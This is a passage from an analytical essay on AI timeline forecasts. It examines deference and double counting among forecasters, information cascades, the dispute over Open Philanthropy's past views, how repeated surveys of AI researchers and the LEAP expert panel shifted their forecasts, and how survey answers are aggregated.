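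The respondents were volunteers from two forums, and probably weren't typical even of those forums. The survey also didn't ask how much weight they gave each name or which date they had taken from it. The date matters because Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040 two months earlier. Respondents who deferred to her in October 2022 should have said 2040, but some may still have been saying 2050.

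The number of people who named themselves is probably too high. The organisers admitted that the line between deferring and holding one's own view is vague, since nobody has settled how much someone must check a borrowed opinion before it counts as their own. Claiming an inside view is also flattering, even anonymously. One reader suggested that the survey showed only whom people *claim* to defer to.

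One respondent, who had probably answered "inside view", later doubted that answer. The respondent's seemingly independent opinion consisted partly of disagreement with other people's methods and partly of intuitions from "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs". Cotra's estimate of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's estimate of five to seven years had influenced this person's forecast more than either would have on a fresh reading. This is close to an anchoring effect, but we can't judge how common it was from one person's recollection.

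People can also defer without noticing when they are given arguments. Someone who hears technical reasons for thinking AI is ten years away may believe those reasons persuaded her, when she trusted the speaker. Even if she did weigh the reasons, she heard only the ones the speaker chose to mention. A useful check is to ask whether she would have accepted the same reasons from someone she didn't admire.

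### How one estimate comes to look like many

The survey's organiser suspected in the launch post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that people were treating each other's forecasts as independent when all of them came from perhaps ten people. A commenter gave an example from 2018, when more than a dozen acquaintances said that AI was about to pass some threshold, because smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter questioned a couple of them and traced the claim back through other people to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Deferring to him therefore led people to the right answer, but a dozen people repeating his view were no better evidence than his view alone.

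Suppose Anna studies the evidence and forecasts 2050, with a typical error of ten years, and four colleagues copy her date. A reader who doesn't know they copied her averages the five forecasts, gets 2050, and trusts the result too much. The average of five independent forecasts of that quality would have a typical error of 4.5 years, but the typical error here is still ten.

The mistake affects her date once she adds her own estimate. Suppose her estimate is 2035, also with a typical error of ten years. If she counts six independent forecasts, including her own, she gives five-sixths of the weight to 2050 and says 2047 or 2048. If she knows that only Anna did any work, she gives each of the two estimates half the weight and says 2042 or 2043. Double counting makes her date five years later, whether or not 2050 is a good forecast.

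Deference also distorts how the group seems to respond to news. If Anna revises her date to 2040 and her colleagues haven't heard, the group's average moves only to 2048. The group looks slow to update, although the one person who examined the evidence moved her date by ten years. When her colleagues adopt her new date, the reader sees four people shorten their timelines at about the same time and may conclude that something important has just happened.

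Most people copy only in part. If *n* equally good forecasters make errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of zero means forecasters' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of one means they all make the same error. At 0.5, five forecasters give as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and 91 give as much as just under two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, but it needn't be very high for additional forecasters to add almost nothing.

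Double counting can turn a weak probability estimate into near certainty. One commenter on the post suggested an experiment in which people give a probability, see someone else's, and answer again. The proposed standard was to multiply the two people's odds, which is right if they have separate evidence and would both have said 50% without it. If two people each say 60%, their odds of 1.5 multiply to 2.25, or 69%. With five such people, the result is 88%. But if four of them just copied the fifth, the right answer is still 60%.

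### Information cascades

Anna's colleagues had no evidence of their own, so no evidence was lost when they copied her. This differs from an *information cascade*, in which people have their own evidence but stop revealing it because they reasonably follow those who spoke before them.

Suppose 25 forecasters take turns predicting whether a milestone will come before or after 2040. Each has private evidence that is right two times in three, and each hears all the earlier answers. The first forecaster follows her own evidence. So does the second, even when it conflicts with the first answer, because the two are then evenly balanced. If both say "after", the third should say "after" even if her own evidence points to "before", because it is outnumbered two to one. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's answer, and she and everyone after her should also say "after", whatever their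 own evidence shows.

A group like this settles on the wrong answer about 20% of the time, and adding more people to the line wouldn't lower that rate. If all 25 people wrote down what their own evidence suggested before hearing anyone else, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

A reader who learns that four people copied Anna can stop counting them as separate opinions. In a cascade, knowing who followed whom isn't enough, because the followers never revealed their own evidence. People can fix this by stating what they would think if they set other people's opinions aside, and they can still defer when making their own decisions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* also recommends saying how one arrived at a date. For example, someone might say she spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but hasn't checked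 the model's assumptions.

A few forecasters already try to separate their own views from those of others. One, who sees a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, usually gives probabilities close to their personal view to avoid cascades of deference. Deferring to others would make this forecaster's range slightly wider and the median later. But the separation is incomplete, because the forecaster formed that personal view by talking to many people.

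The 2022 survey is evidence of deference but not of a cascade. To show a cascade, we'd need to know what people's own evidence supported before they followed someone else.

### Misjudging what colleagues think

Deference can also mislead people who are wrong about what their colleagues believe. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. It asked participants for the probability that such systems would exist by 2040, then asked them to guess the median answer in their own field. Accurate guesses could increase their pay.

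The 18 specialists in AI research and policy guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.01). Researchers who study digital minds guessed 42% when their median was 50.5%, though that gap could easily be chance. The philosophers and other academics were almost exactly right. The seven professional forecasters guessed too high, at about 30% when their median was 15%.

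Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. The AI specialists may have believed they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that their colleagues were too cautious. Social pressure may discourage people from expressing short timelines in public, which would make such views seem rarer than they are. Or the survey may have attracted people with short timelines, while participants guessed the views of their whole field. In that case, participants may have understood their field quite well and misjudged only who would answer the survey.

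If the misperception is real, deference can reinforce it. Suppose everyone in a group privately believes 50% but thinks the others believe 32%. If each person averages her own view with what she thinks the others believe, everyone publishes 41%, which makes the group look more cautious than it is. This is a reason to ask colleagues for their numbers instead of guessing. However, one small survey about machine consciousness is weak evidence that AI researchers generally misjudge each other's timelines.

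### Did the report steer Open Philanthropy's money?

A timeline estimate matters more if the people who defer to it control money. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked insiders to correct his account of Open Philanthropy's past behavior. He believed it had expected AGI in about 30 years and put the chance of ruin from AI at under 10%. In his account, it based its grants on these mistaken views and promoted them at the expense of better ones.

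His main evidence was that the funder's staff had told him in person that Cotra's report and Carlsmith's 2021 report represented the outlook that would decide whether MIRI got funding. Learning that staff had discussed other views wouldn't change his mind, because an organisation can tolerate dissent without acting on it. He wanted examples, from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, of people with shorter timelines directing substantial funding or of the funder publicly promoting their views.

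Some people who disagreed with him accepted part of his description. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that "about 30 years" and "about 10%" fairly summarised the funder's views in 2020. But the researcher thought these views had made little difference to technical grants, because funders prefer to prepare for early AI, where their work is more likely to matter. Another commenter had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than those figures suggest. Karnofsky, who oversaw the work from 2016 to 2022, wrote that he had spent significant time on what the funder should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

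A funder can have a late median and still spend most of its money on early scenarios. Suppose it gives AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. It thinks a grant aimed at that scenario would do 10 units of good if AI arrived by then, and a grant aimed at later dates would do 1 unit if it didn't. The early grant has an expected value of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units and the late one 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the money should go to the early scenario. Yudkowsky could therefore be wrong about what Open Philanthropy funded even if he was right about what it believed.

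He replied to this defence by comparing the funder to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats. Conceding a small chance of early disaster may do harm if it makes people who see a large chance look hysterical. He also thought that researchers learn what their funders want to hear. But the researcher from the funded centre remembered an Open Philanthropy employee who refused to reveal a belief so that grantees wouldn't adjust their own to match.

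The same researcher thought that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, more because of its reputation for careful thinking than because of its money, and that rationalists (the community around LessWrong) had deferred to Yudkowsky for much the same reason. The researcher also thought both groups tended to underestimate how much they deferred. This fits the survey, where Cotra was the most popular answer apart from "myself" and Yudkowsky was in the next group.

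### Whether the report made people too slow

The effect of the report's publicity depends on what people would have believed without it. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that many effective altruists had expected AI even later, so the report moved them in the right direction. Forecasters outside effective altruism were also more conservative than Cotra. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Cotra's model had given 47% for transformative AI becoming affordable by then. The milestones differ, but probably not by enough to make the superforecasters more optimistic than Cotra about AI progress.

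The gap was larger for spending on training. One reply to Yudkowsky noted that the 2020 report had forecast billion-dollar training runs by 2025, whereas the superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2030 to cost $100 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* adds that the tournament's forecasters expected transformative AI later than the date Cotra's model gives even with their inputs. If they had simply adopted her conclusions, they would have given earlier dates.

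But the report could have shortened outsiders' timelines while lengthening those of people closer to the subject. The philosopher William MacAskill remembered that many people in 2017, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an exercise from the same year in which eight people, most or all of them institute staff, drew probability curves without seeing each other's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Moving to 2050 would have made the typical participant's date 16 years later.

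Ord offered these dates to rebut Yudkowsky's claim that effective altruists in Oxford had expected AI too late. His exercise also followed the remedy for cascades, since nobody had to speak after a respected colleague. Although the curves were hidden, the cluster around 2034 may partly reflect what the staff had already told each other. Even so, the medians spanned 55 years, which a single published figure for the group would not have shown.

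One commenter remembered that about two people close to Open Philanthropy gave a confidential talk in 2018. The speakers took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so publicly, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the warning that it was dangerous. If others also kept quiet, the public record would have made informed opinion look more conservative than it was, and readers who deferred to that record would have given dates that were too late.

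Other people relied on the report without accepting its date. Kokotajlo wrote that "everyone's timelines should be derived from variations on Ajeya's model", but when he changed its parameters to ones he found more plausible, he got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that a method that can give 2030 as easily as 2050 only dresses up an intuition. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he admitted that people often fit models to what they already believe. Counting mentions of Cotra in a survey can't distinguish people like Kokotajlo from people who copied the 2050 date.

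### What the testimony can establish

In late 2025, the people in this dispute were recalling what they and their colleagues had believed up to nine years earlier. They knew how fast AI had progressed since, and many of them had reputations at stake. Their most credible statements are those that went against their own side. The researcher who defended Open Philanthropy accepted the 30-year figure. Karnofsky, who by then put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, granted that his old timelines might count as bad. Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him is good evidence of the impression applicants got, but weaker evidence of how the funder chose its grants. The claim that most of the money targeted shorter timelines was also an impression, and nobody supported it with a count of grants.

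Documents from the time can settle some narrower points. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that his belief in a more than 10% chance of AGI before 2036 was important to how highly Open Philanthropy prioritised AI. Cotra's report came four years later, so it can't have caused that decision, and her estimate of about 15% by 2036 gave him little reason to reverse it. Another question was whether Open Philanthropy had held back Davidson's later report, which implied shorter timelines, until ChatGPT made such views respectable. Someone who helped build Davidson's model replied that the basic version had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021.

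It is also hard to say what Open Philanthropy believed as an organisation. *Three key issues I've changed my mind about* explains that the funder deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers when it chose causes and grants. Decisions therefore didn't all have to follow one official median, but an influential employee's timeline could still affect a lot of money. The best test would be to compare internal grant assessments, including rejected applications, from before and after September 2020. If the report influenced funding, similar proposals should have had different outcomes after it appeared.

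We also don't know yet how wrong the date was. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, pointed out in the same discussion that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires world economic growth of 20–30% a year. He thought 2050 was still a reasonable median for that, though his own was 2045. Yudkowsky's criticism is more persuasive as an objection to weak reasoning than as a claim that events have refuted the date.

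### Whom Cotra defers to

Cotra later wrote that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She thought they understood the arguments she cared about as well as she did and had much more practical experience with the most capable AI systems, which she still didn't use regularly in her own work. This is a good reason to defer because it is specific about what they know that she doesn't.

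It also means that someone who still takes her timeline from Cotra is partly taking it from those engineers. A reader who counts Cotra, METR and Redwood as three independent sources is counting some evidence more than once. The engineers' views change too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises an earlier forecast for AI progress in 2026 from slightly slower than in 2025 to a good deal faster. Its author had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's task suite, but they turned out to be about twenty times as long. Anyone who borrowed the earlier forecast needs to hear about that correction, which is likely to take longer to reach her if she got the forecast through several other people.

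## Repeated surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to the present

The people who named Cotra as their source in 2022 were readers of two forums, and most AI researchers probably never opened her report. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who recently published at leading AI conferences about their expectations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar survey that a different team ran in 2019. The table shows the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%.

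| Answers collected | People | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| September 2019–March 2020 | 296 | 2060 | 41 | |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The HLMI dates for 2016, 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives a slightly different date of 2059 for the 2022 survey, and Zhang and colleagues get 2058 for the 2016 survey because they combine the same answers differently. About 20% of the researchers contacted in 2019 responded, and 17% in 2022. Only 296 of the 524 responses in 2019 were usable, mostly because the other respondents had skipped the forecasting questions.

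The HLMI date stayed near 2060 for six years and then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016, but six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had changed by only about two years.

Cotra's report came out between the 2019 and 2022 surveys, and the surveyed researchers' estimate was 2060 both before and after it. The report and the surveys used different milestones, but if her estimate of 2050 had influenced the whole field, the researchers' estimate should have moved earlier by 2022. The deference described in the previous section seems to have been mostly confined to people close to the AI safety community.

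The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date barely changed, and then moved 48 years earlier by 2023. The net change from 2016 to 2023 was 20 years earlier for FAOL and 14 for HLMI, so part of FAOL's 48-year fall reversed an earlier rise that nobody has explained. Although the FAOL date fell by more years than the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait shrank by about 35% for both, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from about 142 to 93 for FAOL, as would happen if researchers expected all progress to be about one and a half times as fast.

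Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. The forecast dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Compared with 2016, however, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Some of that shift was unavoidable because the survey kept every task, whether or not AI could already do it, and researchers answering in 2023 couldn't give a date before 2023. A task that people in 2016 expected by 2020 could therefore only move later.

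### How many answers become one date

Each researcher gives three points. In 2023, for example, the median answers about HLMI among people who gave years for fixed probabilities were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts need a full curve for each person to combine these answers with those from people who gave probabilities for fixed years. They also need the curves to compare surveys, because "in 20 years" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey.

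The usual choice, a gamma curve, has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's points but usually not all three. In the example, a gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years, close to the 50 she gave. It fits other answers badly. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. A gamma curve also always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the belief that the milestone may never come.

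The analysts then have to combine the curves. Suppose three researchers give these probabilities for HLMI:

| | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Second researcher | 30% | 60% | 84% |
| Third researcher | 6% | 24% | 36% |
| Mean | 42% | 60% | 73% |
| Median | 30% | 60% | 84% |

AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each year and finds the year when it passes 50%. Here that is about 2049, if we draw straight lines between the points. The median passes 50% in about 2053. It also rises more steeply, because the mean gives some weight to the most extreme respondents at both ends. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of each of the gamma curve's two parameters across all respondents, partly because outliers affect this method less.

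Averaging the years that respondents gave would not produce a useful estimate, because a few extremely large answers dominate the mean. When the 2023 survey asked some respondents how many years it would be until FAOL was 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

Adamczewski reran the 2023 data with many combinations of these choices. The type of curve hardly affected the combined forecast, even though some individual fits were very poor. Taking the median instead of the mean changed the spread a lot but left the 50% year about the same. The forecast depended most on whether HLMI and FAOL were treated as two wordings of one question.

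| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of exact-fitting curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL date is 2110, while the survey paper's is 2116. He prefers the pooled version with moderate confidence, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

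Pooling gives readers a fairer summary than quoting HLMI alone, but it hides a split over FAOL. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one camp of researchers gave FAOL probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. A 50% date of 2110 or 2116 describes neither camp. The combined curve also takes more than 700 years to climb from 50% to 80%, so a change of a few percentage points can move the 50% date by a decade or more, which makes the fall of 48 years less impressive than it sounds.

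A larger sample makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce this disagreement. The 2023 survey reports a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 survey because it had more respondents, but their answers varied as much as before. In the pooled analysis, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

### What can change besides people's minds

These surveys are repeated cross-sections, meaning that they put the same question to a new sample each time. They can show whether the field's average forecast has moved. They can't show who moved it, because hardly anyone's answers appear twice. If the same share *s* of the field stays on from one survey to the next, the change in the average has two parts:

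$$\text{change}=s\times(\text{change among those who stayed})+(1-s)\times(\text{newcomers}-\text{leavers})$$

Suppose half the researchers in the field stay and each move their estimate two years earlier, while the other half are replaced by newcomers whose estimates are 24 years earlier than their predecessors'. The average estimate then moves 13 years earlier, although no one has revised their own by more than two years.

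A change in respondents' backgrounds could also shift the average forecast, even if no one revised their own. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that the expected wait was 49% shorter among those with Asian degrees. If one group expects HLMI in 20 years and the other in 40, raising the first group's share of respondents from 30% to 50% cuts the average wait from 34 years to 30.

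The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias by career stage or country less likely, but people who had recently become excited or worried about AI may still have been more willing to respond.

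Turnover is a poor explanation for the earlier dates in 2023, because only fourteen months had passed since the 2022 survey. The field changed far more between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date moved by one year. Question wording doesn't explain the earlier dates either. Both surveys split respondents between the same two question styles, and even the 2023 respondents given the style that produced later dates predicted a shorter wait than the full 2022 sample did. For HLMI, the change among people given fixed probabilities was very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0001). Many researchers must have given earlier dates than they would have given the year before.

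It is harder to determine whether researchers had changed their beliefs or only what they were willing to say. The 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed letters about AI safety, and the first moves towards regulation. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper by an academic AI researcher, the field became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for promising too much. A researcher who privately expected HLMI in 2045 might have said 2060 in 2022 to sound sober, then felt able to say 2045 in 2023. The same paper describes colleagues who expect AI to overtake people at all intellectual work before long, yet seem to carry on with their lives as usual, so a survey answer may not reflect a belief that the respondent acts on.

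Some of the other answers are evidence against a general wave of excitement. Such excitement should also have raised researchers' estimates of what would follow HLMI, but in both years the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession in the same period.

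But researchers' reports about their own work don't explain the fall very well either. Respondents said whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it, and the share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. That share was highest when the forecast dates were latest, and it rose only slightly in the year when they fell. Because the question covers a whole career, the answers may not reflect one unusual year. Still, they suggest that many respondents were reacting more to news about AI as a whole, including other people's reactions to it, than to results in their own specialty.

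### The people asked twice

To find out whether individuals changed their minds, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 responses and could match 49 of them to the same person's 2016 answers to the same style of question. As far as they knew, no one had previously asked the same people for a second forecast of AI progress.

The combined HLMI date for respondents who took both surveys moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019. The same method gave 2058 for the whole 2016 sample, so the returning respondents had started out fairly typical. For the new 2019 sample it gave 2060, almost unchanged from the whole 2016 sample.

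The 14-year shift was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Answers vary so widely that a few respondents can produce a shift that large. When the 2023 survey asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, the answers ranged from 7 to 50 years even after the lowest and highest 15% were dropped. If five or six of the 49 respondents in 2019 had been more pessimistic, the combined date could have shifted by years.

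The two 2019 groups also answered different questions. The recontacted group saw the original definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The new sample forecast an easier milestone, at which machines together outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This difference explains part of the gap between 2060 and 2076. It also weakens the evidence for the apparent stability since 2016. If views had stayed the same and respondents had read the definition carefully, the easier milestone should have produced an earlier date. It didn't, so either researchers had become slightly more pessimistic, as the recontacted group's answers suggest, or they don't read definitions closely. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own surveys because of the changed definition.

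The panel is too small to show that researchers' HLMI forecasts moved later, but it gives no evidence that they moved earlier. The 2019 respondents did, however, expect AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models were the reason. A researcher could consistently make that revision without changing her HLMI date, because HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last and hardest task. If she thinks that task is wiring a house, progress in machine writing gives her little reason to expect it sooner.

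In 2022 AI Impacts prepared a larger comparison of this kind. It invited everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the same questions as before instead of a new random selection.

### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

People often dismiss these dates on the grounds that experts have always predicted human-level AI in about 20 years, which is soon enough to attract funding but distant enough to avoid embarrassment. The usual source is a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected dated predictions and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeated the idea in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that predictions "tend to cluster around 'in 25 years or so'", no matter when one asks.

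Even taken at face value, "over a third" means that most of the predictions fell outside the range. Public statements are also a biased sample of opinion, because someone who thinks AI is 80 years away has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to quote them. Surveys are a better test because they also reach people who wouldn't offer a date publicly.

Müller and Bostrom summarise several earlier polls, which don't fit the claim well. In a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists, those who chose 50 years or longer for adult human-level intelligence outnumbered those who expected it within 20 years by more than two to one. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 7% said within 25 years, and 82% said more than 50 years or never. A 2011 survey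 of 35 conference participants gave a median of 2050, 39 years ahead.

Müller and Bostrom's own poll, in 2012 and 2013, comes closest to supporting the claim, with a median of 2040, about 27 years ahead. But that median depends heavily on who answered. The response rate was 65% among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, 29% among the most-cited AI authors and 10% among members of a Greek professional association. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The most-cited authors expected a wait of about 37 years. The milestone was also easier than in the later surveys, since a machine had only to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Because the milestone and the respondents both differed, the move from 2040 in this poll to 2061 in 2016 is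 not reliable evidence that researchers lost confidence.

The table at the start of this section offers a cleaner test of whether researchers always put HLMI the same number of years away. They said 45 years in 2016, and repeating that answer in 2022 would have moved the date to 2067. Instead, the wait shrank almost year for year, and the date stayed at 2060. Researchers kept to a calendar date, as people do when progress roughly matches their expectations or when they aren't thinking very hard about the question.

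The 2023 survey's estimate was 24 years, the first in the series to fall within the 15-to-25-year range. The estimated wait had nearly halved in seven years, whereas it would have stayed the same if the predicted date had moved back a year with each passing year. Read without the earlier surveys, the 2023 result could be mistaken for another prediction that AI is always 20 years away.

### Newer surveys and the survival of 2047

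AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. But the answers were nearly two years old by the time they were published, and some already looked wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, he writes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

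*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Because the question was about policy, the answers can't extend the series of forecast dates. A researcher might want a slowdown because she expects HLMI in 2030, or because she expects it in 2060 and thinks society will need all of that time.

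The 2023 result also became a published anchor. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A reader of this literature would usually see the HLMI date, 2047, and rarely the FAOL date, 2116, though both came from the same survey. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues gave both dates in their summary for policymakers and described 2047 as the median of the most recent large-scale expert survey, which researchers had answered more than two years earlier.

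## Panels: do the same people change their minds?

Very few AI researchers have answered the same questions twice. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 repeat respondents in 2019, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts only 45 among the 740 respondents to the 2022 survey. A panel deliberately surveys the same people again, so turnover in the field can't explain a shift in their answers.

The first panel to follow AI experts continuously is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025.

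### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers wanted people whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

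A survey, or "wave", goes out roughly every month with five or six questions. Each question comes with background data and detailed rules for deciding the answer. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. All this should discourage careless answers, though a prize for an accurate forecast about 2040 is too far off to be a strong incentive.

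The people who agreed to join differed somewhat from those invited. Of those who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of invitees. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results. Dropout is a bigger concern for measuring whether people change their minds. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. If those who left were the least interested in AI news, those who stayed may have revised their views more than the whole panel would have.

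LEAP has no teams or debates, but its organisers publish the results of each wave and want panellists to compare their own forecasts with other people's. By the time a panellist answers a question again, she may have seen nine months of new AI systems and the median answer of several hundred colleagues. If she changes her forecast, the LEAP data will show the change, but it will be hard to tell what caused it.

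### One question, nine months apart

The panel's first repeated question concerned the impact of AI on society by 2040. Panellists answered it in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The upper levels are the ones that matter for AI:

| Level | Description | Examples |
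|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, printing press |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Each panellist divides 100% probability among the levels. Her expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. Someone who gives 20% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 30% to level 9 has an expected level of 8.1. To raise it by 0.2, she could move 20 percentage points up by one level, or 10 points up by two.

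The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, and made the same comparison for the public:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 panellists, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. A change within one level can still be substantial, since one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. A panellist who went from 7.2 to 8.1, for example, would be counted in the 74%.

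The 11% are surprising, because it's hard to think of news from those nine months that should have made anyone expect so much less of AI. If individual changes follow a bell curve, shares of 15% and 11% imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 of a level, more than four times the experts' average shift. Individual answers therefore changed quite a lot, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Some of the change must be noise, since few people could reproduce a distribution over ten levels from the previous summer even if their beliefs hadn't changed. The organisers could measure the noise by asking some panellists the same question twice within a fortnight. Until they do, it is safer to rely on the group averages than on any one person's change.

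As groups, both experts and superforecasters did move toward level 8. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters had changed from level 7 to level 8 by spring 2026.

Most of the experts' extra confidence concerned the middle of the scale. Between the first wave and the later one, their average probability that AI would reach at least level 8 rose from 63% to 70%, and their average for at least level 9 rose from 32% to 35%. These averages include everyone who answered each wave, so the people differ slightly. The Industrial Revolution is another of the panel's examples of a level 9 technology, so Cotra's transformative AI would begin at roughly level 9, where the experts moved by about three percentage points.

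Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. The superforecasters may have learned more from the same news because they had expected less progress. They may also have read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes the first kind of revision. He didn't know at first whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He had also underestimated what steady progress on a logarithmic curve means for test scores, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. He recalls changing his method in response to evidence, but we can't infer from this how the other panellists revised.

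### Why impact by 2040 isn't an AGI date

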